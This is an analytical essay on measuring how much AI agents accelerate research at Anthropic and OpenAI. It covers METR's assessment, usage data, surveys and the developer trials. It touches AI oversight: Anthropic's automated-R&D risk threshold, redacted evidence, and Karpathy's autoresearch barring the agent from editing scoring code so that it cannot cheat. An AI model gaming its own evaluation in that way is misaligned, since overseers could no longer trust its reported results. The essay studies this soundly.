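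By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks of the work under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic gives the example of Claude finding the fault in a broken pipeline, repairing it and testing the repair, then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. This work, like OpenAI's, is on private infrastructure.

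The 26 percent figure combines every kind of task, from routine code to the choice of research directions, so it does not show whether Claude led any novel work. If 40 percent of Anthropic's work were novel, for instance, all the work that Claude led could still have come from the other 60 percent. The index could in principle separate familiar work from novel work, because its sample averages about 40 tasks for each of the 378 most detailed categories.

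The figure for automation at level 3 and above is more informative. Less than 10 percent of the work was below that level, so most novel work could have been below it only if very little of the work was novel. The table shows the minimum share of novel work at level 3 or above under different assumptions about how much of the work was novel.

| Share of all work that is novel | Smallest share of novel work at level 3 or above |
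| --- | --- |
| 10% | Just above 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% |

For example, if novel work made up 40 percent of the total, at most 10 of those 40 percentage points could be below level 3, so at least three-quarters of the novel work would be at level 3 or above. This is a problem for the argument that AI barely helps with research. Novelty can cancel a lab's advantages only if it affects a large share of the work, but in that case AI would already be doing large chunks of most of the novel work.

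That conclusion depends on Claude's ratings, which measure how much of a task was automated rather than how much time was saved. An agent could write most of the code for a new method, and the researcher could spend as long correcting it as it would have taken to write by hand. The task might deserve level 3 even though its speedup was 1. Karpathy's experience with nanochat shows how this could happen, since the agents readily produced code that he did not want.

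Claude may also be rating the work from incomplete records. An agent leaves a record of every file it reads and every command it runs, while a researcher who goes for a walk and works out why a result looks wrong may leave one sentence in a chat thread. Tasks that are mostly thinking could be missing from the sample or appear more automated than they were. To check for this, people who did the tasks could rate a random selection of them without seeing Claude's ratings. If their ratings were much lower for tasks that need research taste, the 90 percent figure would be too high for the work that matters most here.

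The weights could push the index in the other direction. Suppose two tasks each take a person 20 hours, and Claude then takes the lead on one, reducing the person's time on it to 5 hours. Claude leads 20 percent of the work (5 of 25 hours) if the weights are the hours people now spend, but half if they are the hours the tasks would take without AI. Weights based on current hours would therefore make the index rise more slowly as agents saved people more time.

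The index can also rise when staff take on additional work. A reader commented on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the fraction of work done by AI is not a very useful measure because AI changes what work a company does. If an agent produces 30 plots that nobody would have made by hand, they add to the work that AI leads even if the researcher's original project takes just as long. People may also stop doing some work, and anything they stopped doing between February and July would be missing from a sample taken in July.

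The jump from less than 1 to 26 percent in six months may partly reflect where the scale separates level 3 from level 4. If Claude already did large chunks of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them up to level 4, and the people doing those tasks might have noticed only that they had to intervene less often. The rise is still hard to explain unless agents took over more of the work, because a task counts as led by AI only when the person's role is limited to supervising, correcting and approving.

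Outsiders have had few ways to check these figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal data, including the measures in the index. METR had extensive access for its assessment that November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

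Another set of records from Anthropic suggests that people's time may become the limit. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people does not fully explain the increase in output. But the measures of output, such as the amount of code written, do not capture how much of it was useful for research.

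Human attention became the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they began building tools to monitor the agents. The burden may be greater for novel work, because an agent that runs ten experiments with ambiguous results overnight leaves a researcher to interpret them all in the morning. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers now emphasise autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise and implementation skills.

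## Whether labs gain more or less than ordinary firms

A lab can use agents heavily without improving its models any faster. To find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They studied internal benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

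Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

Comparing Anthropic with its own past can test part of the argument from novelty, because AI could hardly double a lab's rate of progress without helping substantially with research. But the comparison cannot show that labs gain more than ordinary firms.

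### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR estimates that the best scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

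*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on which models the calculation includes and how the index treats task difficulty. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

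Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models also make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible, whereas with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. But Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. Models also now do so well on many of the benchmarks that further improvement is hard to measure.

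METR also based its judgement on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to trust that judgement. But there is reason for caution too, because METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

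### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so METR is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, better ideas developed without AI, and more computing power for experiments remain possible causes.

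The interviews did not settle what caused the acceleration. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. METR concluded that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The 80 percent is therefore a subjective estimate, though the people who made it saw much more evidence than other outsiders.

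The remark about skipped experiments shows how help with coding can lead to more new research. A day or two of programming was enough to stop a researcher from testing an idea, and agents have made that step quick. Many of those ideas may have needed only familiar code, so the remark is not evidence that agents can write code for unusual methods.

If AI has nearly doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In Cotra's model, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the labour speedup. Better methods are also only one source of progress, alongside training compute. The calculation below applies both points to METR's estimates, assuming that better methods and training compute contributed equally to earlier progress and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate.

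Under METR's main estimate, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. If methods provided half of the earlier progress, they now have to improve 1 + 0.72/0.5 = 2.44 times as fast to produce that speedup. That requires a labour speedup of 2.44², or about 6.

| Rise in the index, compared with the old rate | Progress with AI's part only | Labour speedup needed | Largest share of the work that AI could have left no faster |
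| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× | 1.08× | 1.3× | 74% |
| 1.4× | 1.32× | 2.7× | 37% |
| 1.9× | 1.72× | 6.0× | 17% |
| 2.9× | 2.52× | 16× | 6% |

The last column follows from Amdahl's law, assuming that the work AI speeds up takes no time. Under METR's main estimate, work that AI does not speed up could fill at most 17 percent of a week without AI. If novel work filled half of that week, AI would have to make that work at least three times as fast.

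So the main estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is useless for novel work and that such work makes up much of the job. The estimate of 1.4 is easier to reconcile with that view, and the estimate of 1.1 is compatible with almost any view. Cotra's own figure is perhaps 10, higher than the one in the table, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one then takes more work.

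These speedup estimates could be too high for two reasons. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, a smaller labour speedup would explain the same progress. Researchers may also have changed how they work, for example by testing twenty rough ideas instead of thinking hard about three. Progress could then accelerate even though the thinking took as long as before.

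### Why the gains may not carry over to vaguer work

Most tasks in the index's benchmarks have clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Wei's argument about verification is a reason for doubt, since it implies that models may improve much more slowly at choosing the next experiment than at tasks with clear answers.

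Models also seem to have improved on vaguer tasks, based on Anthropic's own figures. Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. But the result of a vague coding request is still easier to judge than a research direction, because someone can usually run the finished program.

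The limitation also weakens the comparison with ordinary firms less than it may appear to. The index measures the models that Anthropic's researchers produced, not the work they did to produce them. To raise a model's score on clear tasks, researchers still have to invent training methods and interpret small gains that may be due to chance. AI could have helped them with that work even if the resulting model is no better at handling vague requests.

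METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore seems to come mostly from AI helping people.

### Anthropic's August risk report

METR also assessed Anthropic's published claims about its own speed. In a risk report that August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

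The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

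Anthropic's earlier report, from February, had fared worse. METR (2026) found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a staff survey that was weak evidence. In August, Anthropic's public wording was more cautious than its private wording, although a company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was that autumn, might want to exaggerate its speed.

### Who uses agents most

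Staff at the same company have similar access to tools, so comparing jobs within a company reveals more about how the work affects AI use than comparing companies does. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied use of OpenAI's Codex agent by the company's own staff, outside organisations and individual customers. In June 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

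If novelty made agents useless, researchers should have had less reason than lawyers to expand their use. But lawyers are a poor comparison group because they write little code and hardly used Codex in January. Engineers who maintain OpenAI's products would be a better one, since they share the researchers' skills and do more familiar work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that use grew faster among researchers than among the company's other teams, which also suggests that novelty doesn't make agents useless.

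Neither result shows a benefit. A researcher's agent may write many tokens because it is making progress, or because it keeps failing to implement an unusual method. Researchers can also start long experiments that keep agents busy for hours, while a lawyer checking a contract may save as much time with far less output.

The gap between OpenAI and outside organisations is very large.

| | OpenAI staff | Outside organisations |
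| --- | --- | --- |
| Active users who use Codex | Almost all, each week | 17.3%, over 28 days |
| Codex's share of the average engineer's output from Codex and ChatGPT | More than 90% | 26.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once during a week in June | 10.7% | 67.4% |

The second row compares engineers with engineers, so the gap is not simply because other organisations employ fewer programmers. However, OpenAI's data exclude the use of Claude Code and other companies' agents by engineers at those organisations, so the true gap in agent use is probably smaller than the table suggests.

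Johnston and colleagues attribute OpenAI's heavy use to its staff knowing the models well, sharing tips, receiving training and having no usage limits. They also found that outside organisations now use Codex much as OpenAI did in the second half of 2025, which puts them roughly six to eleven months behind. A research company therefore adopted agents sooner than firms whose work is generally more conventional, despite the novelty of its own work.

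Johnston and colleagues also sorted requests by type. Organisations concentrated more on writing and understanding code, while OpenAI's staff used Codex more for research, business tasks and engineering operations. The research category is weak evidence about novel work, because the classification groups it with general office tasks such as data analysis, and it may include looking things up.

Labs also have a cost advantage. The median OpenAI researcher uses agent work that would cost $2,400 a day at outside prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few ordinary firms would spend that much on one programmer. OpenAI does not pay the retail price, though it gives up something when its staff use chips that could serve customers.

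### How early labs get new models

Public records give only rough dates for internal use. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so researchers already using it in July and August had a lead of one to three months, or longer if they started before July. The security restrictions in August made that lead less useful.

Anthropic also uses models before releasing them. A chart in its *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Outsiders can catch up with such a model only when Anthropic or a competitor sells one as good, so the lead has no fixed end.

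When a lab does release a model, two months seems a reasonable estimate of its lead over outside firms. The value of that lead depends on how fast agents improve. OpenAI's unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent, or about 3.3 percentage points a month. If better models caused all of that rise, an outside firm two months behind would have a success rate of about 39 percent instead of 46.

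The earlier calculation used invented times, in which a three-hour task takes half an hour to explain and check. With those times, the firm's speedup would be 1.29 and the lab's 1.42, so early access would make the lab about 10 percent faster. This estimate is probably too high for a typical two months, because some of the measured rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated. It could be too low when a new model makes a whole kind of task possible. Either way, two months of early access probably matters less than the fact that outside organisations are six to eleven months behind OpenAI in how they use agents.

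### Coding speedups in ordinary firms

Firms outside the labs also use agents heavily once they adopt them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures, like OpenAI's, measure use but not time saved.

Evidence on time saved is thinner. Johnston and colleagues summarise 2026 work by Demirer and colleagues, who show that large gains on individual tasks may not translate fully into final output, because people still have to do later steps, which become the bottleneck. For example, a programmer may finish a feature in a third of the time but wait just as long as before for a colleague to review it. In a second paper, Demirer's group found that AI helps most when it can carry out several consecutive steps.

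Other studies come closer to measuring a speedup, but in settings that differ from ordinary programming. Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two products from the search company Perplexity on matched tasks and found that the more autonomous one reduced completion time. In a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, office workers with an AI tool saved time, especially on email, but showed little sign of taking on more or different tasks. METR's randomised trial of open-source developers did measure coding time, but with tools from early 2025. None of these studies measures the speedup for programmers at an ordinary firm who use the agents of late 2026.

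Even a reliable figure from such firms could not be compared directly with METR's factor of two, which measures how fast Anthropic's models improve. A bank has no equivalent index, and converting faster progress into faster labour gave results from 1.3 to 16, depending on which of METR's estimates was used.

Comparing labs with ordinary firms by code output also has problems, though it looks easier. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. If AI-written code is twice as long as a person's code for the same purpose, the increase is only fourfold. If half of the additional code is also worthless, useful code increases only 2.5-fold. An ordinary firm might need a different correction, because a lab's researchers can write many throwaway scripts for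 experiments, while a bank has to maintain most of the code it adds.

### A comparison that would answer the question

Researchers at a lab, product engineers at the same lab and engineers at ordinary firms could record their work in the same way. Each would list their tasks for the coming weeks, and a colleague would rate how much each task involves a new method, private context or an ambiguous result. A random draw would then decide whether the person could use a current agent or only one from a year earlier, since few people would now agree to work without AI. The recorded time would include explaining the task, checking the output and fixing mistakes, up to the point when a reviewer who did not know which agent the person had used accepted the work.

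| Comparison | What it would measure |
| --- | --- |
| Novel and familiar tasks done by the same researchers | How much novelty reduces the help |
| Familiar tasks at the lab and at ordinary firms, with the same agent | The value of the lab's skill and working practices |
| The lab's unreleased model and the best public one, on the same kinds of task | The value of early access |

Amdahl's law could then be used to combine the speedups on each kind of task into an overall speedup for each group, weighting each task by the share of the group's week it would take with the older agent. The result would show whether the lab or the firm gained more, and how much novelty had reduced the lab's lead. It would understate the total gain from AI, because agents from a year earlier already helped. Long research projects would also need a later check, since a reviewer might accept a conclusion that proves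 wrong at larger scale.

Release dates offer an easier but less reliable comparison. A lab's staff get a new model some weeks before ordinary firms do, so if the model helps, accepted work should rise first at the lab and then at the firms. The sizes of the two increases would show who gained more from the same model. Slow adoption would make the increase at the firms harder to see, and other improvements to the agents could arrive at the same time. But half of the necessary dates already exist, because METR's assessment used the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

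## What researchers report, and how far such reports can be trusted

Researchers can describe which parts of a project an agent sped up and which tasks they never give it. Usage records and benchmark trends show little of this. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic give similar accounts of where AI helps them and where it doesn't, but their estimates of how much time it saves are less reliable. In 2025, METR compared such estimates with measured times and found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

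### Anthropic's engineers and researchers in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code. The respondents reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work on average and put their productivity gain at 50 percent (Anthropic, 2025). They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28 percent of their work, with a productivity gain of 20 percent.

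If 59 percent is a share of working time, and Claude had no effect on the rest, then work with Claude went about 1.85 times as fast as work without it (0.41 + 0.59 × 1.85 = 1.5). But the respondents estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work otherwise. This included exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand and extras that were merely nice to have, such as interactive dashboards. Without this additional work, their output may have risen by only about 20 percent instead of 50, and the value of the remaining gain depends on how useful the additional work was.

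The pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, was the closest to frontier research. Building new features made up 54.6 percent of its Claude Code use, and much of that was running extra experiments. Agents were evidently useful to people whose work involves new methods, though an extra experiment may need only a small change to existing code.

Staff mostly delegated tasks that they could check easily, that were separate from the rest of a project, or that bored them. They also used Claude in areas they didn't know well. One person gave Claude all throwaway debugging and research code but did anything conceptually difficult themselves. People kept control of high-level planning and of design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation, and they reported the smallest gains for design and planning. This pattern fits the argument that AI helps less when a result is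 hard to judge.

Lack of private context was a problem too. One employee called the "cold start problem" probably the biggest obstacle, because Claude began each task without the employee's knowledge of how the team's code worked. Writing a good enough prompt took so long that the employee preferred to do the work by hand. Written notes like those of Lopopolo's team would save some of this time, but they help less with knowledge that changes every week.

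More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Some may have meant work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a quick look. The answer options were also coarse. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people how much they would be able to delegate a year later and offered five bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who expected to delegate 1 percent of their work would have chosen the same band as someone who expected to delegate 19 percent.

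In the transcripts, code design and planning rose from 1 to 10 percent of Claude Code use between February and August 2025, and the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input roughly doubled, from about 10 to 21. These figures don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure what staff asked for, not whether the resulting designs were good.

Results also varied widely around the average gain of 50 percent. Fourteen percent of respondents said Claude had more than doubled their productivity, but some people spent much more time on tasks when they used it. They had to clean up Claude's code and figure out how it worked, since they hadn't written it.

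Anthropic acknowledges that the survey was not anonymous, so employees might have hesitated to criticise their company's main product. It also acknowledges that about half of the respondents answered posts on internal Slack channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. Merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67 percent when the company's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This roughly agrees with the survey, but engineers can also raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

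### What OpenAI's researchers would trade for agents

OpenAI surveyed its staff for its November 2026 report. According to The Rundown AI, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

Suppose a team of ten would give up at most four people to keep its AI agents. If the remaining six could do as much with agents as all ten could without them, agents make each person 10/6, or about 1.7, times as productive. The figure would be lower if the team could choose whom to lose. For example, if the four least productive people did only a quarter of the work, the other six would need a speedup of about 1.3 to make up for them. The figure would be higher if respondents were reluctant to lose colleagues even in a thought experiment, or if they imagined having older agents instead of none.

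A speedup of 1.7 is far below the labour speedup of about 6 implied by METR's main estimate for Anthropic. The two companies may differ, but probably not by that much. Either the simple economic model behind the higher figure exaggerates how much faster people worked, or OpenAI's respondents undervalued their agents. The median may also poorly represent the people who rely on agents most. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agent work a day, nearly ten times the median.

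OpenAI also interviewed researchers, who complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. Anthropic's staff had similarly kept decisions about taste for themselves a year earlier. OpenAI's interviewees said people had come up with the ideas it sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining (the initial training of a model on text) for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

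If this is right, agents have begun to help with method novelty, where Karpathy expected them to be weakest. However, "helped generate" could mean that Codex proposed an idea nobody had considered, or that it ran and plotted the experiments in which a researcher noticed something. Only the first would show that the agent had good ideas, though the second could save as much time. People may also misremember who thought of what in a long exchange with an agent. OpenAI could check its dated session records to see whether each insight first appeared in a researcher's request or in the agent's reply.

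One interviewee, who works with the agents every day, had "no confidence" that researchers' advantage in ideas would last. But this is a forecast, which is weaker evidence than the interviewees' accounts of models they had already built.

### A trial that compared belief with measurement

All of these estimates require people to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how well people can do this. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average.

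Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers chose the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look better by picking easier ones or splitting one task into several. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded how long they worked. Most also recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

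| | Change in time when developers could use AI | Equivalent speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

Because the study had only 16 developers, its estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 40 percent more time with AI tools. Even the low end is a slowdown, yet after weeks of using the tools, the developers still believed that they had been substantially faster with them. The average forecast from machine-learning experts, who included frontier lab staff, was even further off.

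The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with AI and without it.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, which may help explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why the work felt faster even though it took longer.

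The believed speedup of 1.25 was about 1.5 times the measured one. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in August 2025, their reported gain of 50 percent would have been no gain. We have no good reason to expect exactly the same error from different people with newer tools, but an error of this size is large enough to cancel a modest reported gain. It matters less for a large gain, since a reported threefold speedup would still be twofold after the same correction.

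### Familiar code and unwritten knowledge

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help, and the AI was unreliable. The other three factors were the size and complexity of the code, how well the developers knew it, and knowledge about it that nobody had written down.

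AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. An example with invented times shows why expertise can have this effect. An expert on a codebase takes one hour to fix a bug by hand, and a newcomer takes four. If both need 1.2 hours with an agent, the newcomer works 3.3 times as fast as before and the expert 0.8 times as fast, although the agent did equally good work for both.

Staff skill can either increase or reduce the advantage labs get from AI tools. Fluency with the tools should raise a researcher's speedup, but mastery of the lab's code can lower it because the researcher is already fast without help. Labs may therefore gain most when researchers work on code that a colleague wrote. Similarly, Anthropic's staff said they delegated simple tasks in unfamiliar areas, and OpenAI's staff praised agents for troubleshooting shared infrastructure.

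The developers also reported that AI did not use important tacit knowledge, such as a project's unwritten conventions. All of the projects were public and popular, so the models could read the code and had probably seen some of it in training. The trial is therefore evidence that unwritten knowledge can be an obstacle even when the code is public. Unwritten knowledge may change faster in a lab's research code than in these long-established projects, but the trial did not test that.

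These explanations are tentative. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test so many of them separately, and the developers' opinions about why AI failed are self-reports. Researchers could test the role of unwritten knowledge directly by having developers write notes on their projects, then giving those notes to the agent on a random half of the tasks.

Anthropic argued that its staff may have avoided the slowdown by choosing tasks well, because the tasks they said they didn't delegate had features similar to those that caused trouble in the trial. This is reasonable, but the developers in the trial were also free to work without AI when they expected it not to help, and screen recordings show that they did so on only about 16 percent of the tasks where they could use it. If the developers couldn't tell when AI was slowing them down, Anthropic's staff may have had the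 same difficulty. But Anthropic's staff had more practice with agents. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, although those who had were slowed down about as much as the others.

The trial can't show how much AI helps lab researchers now. Its participants worked on ordinary bugs and features in established software they maintained, so it didn't test work with new methods or ambiguous results. The AI tools it used are also long out of date. Even at the time, METR (2025) worried that people would conclude from the result that AI tools were not generally useful. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models, better prompting or training on a project's code would speed up work in the same setting.

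### The follow-up trial

METR repeated the trial with the tools of late 2025. METR (2026) reports that developers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 percent.

The true speedup was probably larger than the trial measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for six of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to seven, or by 30 percent. If the developer withholds four of the six tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers six hours of work, which AI cuts to five, a reduction of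 only 17 percent.

The follow-up trial may understate how much AI helps, because it left out tasks that people were unwilling to do without AI, which may be the ones it does best. OpenAI's usage records probably overstate how much AI helps, because they leave out the tasks that researchers keep for themselves.

Timing single tasks also became misleading once developers ran several agents at once. A developer might spend an hour and a half working on three tasks at once that would each have taken an hour by hand. If the developer records an hour and a half for every task, each one looks slower with AI, although the three together took half as long as they would have by hand. This problem would be severe at a frontier lab such as OpenAI, where The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

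METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. It still concludes that recent AI tools materially speed up developers. So the evidence no longer supports a slowdown like the one in early 2025, but it doesn't show precisely how large the speedup is.

### Saving time and producing value

People can also give misleading answers because the question is unclear. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. It measured speed by asking how much longer tasks would take without AI, and value by asking, for example, how many months a person would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as the previous month's.

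The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. To show how the two can differ, METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website, and the research has hardly advanced.

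The reverse is also possible, since one small experiment that would otherwise never have been run might lead to an important discovery. Questions about value can in principle capture both cases, but they are harder to answer. METR asked the value question in two versions that it intended to be roughly equivalent, and got noticeably different answers.

Some answers were probably too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have corrected too much or had work that suited AI less well.

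The sample was far from random. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and about a third of the participants were academics or PhD students. In retrospect, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the first trial. The groups were different, so this doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong, but it gives reason to doubt that hindsight makes such estimates accurate.

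METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of their salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer. OpenAI's question about headcount avoids that problem because the team would be giving up something it uses to do research, but nobody at OpenAI had to make the trade.

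### Staff surveys in Anthropic's safety reports

Anthropic has also used staff surveys as evidence about how close its models are to automating research. According to METR, the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the card for Mythos Preview reported a Slack poll of 130 people. Among heavy users of Opus 4.5, the median reported gain was about twofold and the mean was more than threefold. A few very high answers must have raised the mean, and METR's experience with tenfold claims suggests that such answers are the least reliable. METR suspects that respondents also count the time AI saved on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

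In May 2026, METR criticised how Anthropic had used such a survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own evidence that people struggle to estimate their gains accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. With fewer than 20 respondents, each answer accounts for more than five percentage points of the result.

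METR also found a gap in the argument the survey was meant to support. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but a model could speed up research substantially long before that.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed if the original report had been its only evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report and published an updated review that took the planned changes into account.

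For future surveys, METR recommends larger samples, finer answer options and questions about value. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge a colleague's gains more accurately than the colleague does. A lab could also take away some respondents' AI tools for a month, with a probability announced in advance. Researchers would then have a reason to answer questions about hypothetical trades realistically, and the lab could see which parts of their work suffered most without AI.

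## Cases where agents worked on new research

Surveys and trials report averages over many kinds of work, but a well-documented case can show exactly what people gave an agent, what it found and whether the finding held up at larger scale. One such case comes from Karpathy, who had found agents unhelpful when he built nanochat.

### Karpathy's return to nanochat

In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said the newer models produced better work, stayed coherent for longer and kept going on large tasks. He was describing programming in general, though, so his remark doesn't show that agents had become good at writing code that has no precedent.

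In March Karpathy gave agents a new job on the same project, which was to improve the training of a small language model by trial and error. With his tool autoresearch, an agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and checks the loss on text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries something else. Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the agent may change only one file. It may not change the code that prepares the data and scores the model, which removes the easiest ways to cheat. The person writes instructions in plain text and, according to Karpathy (2026), doesn't touch the Python files.

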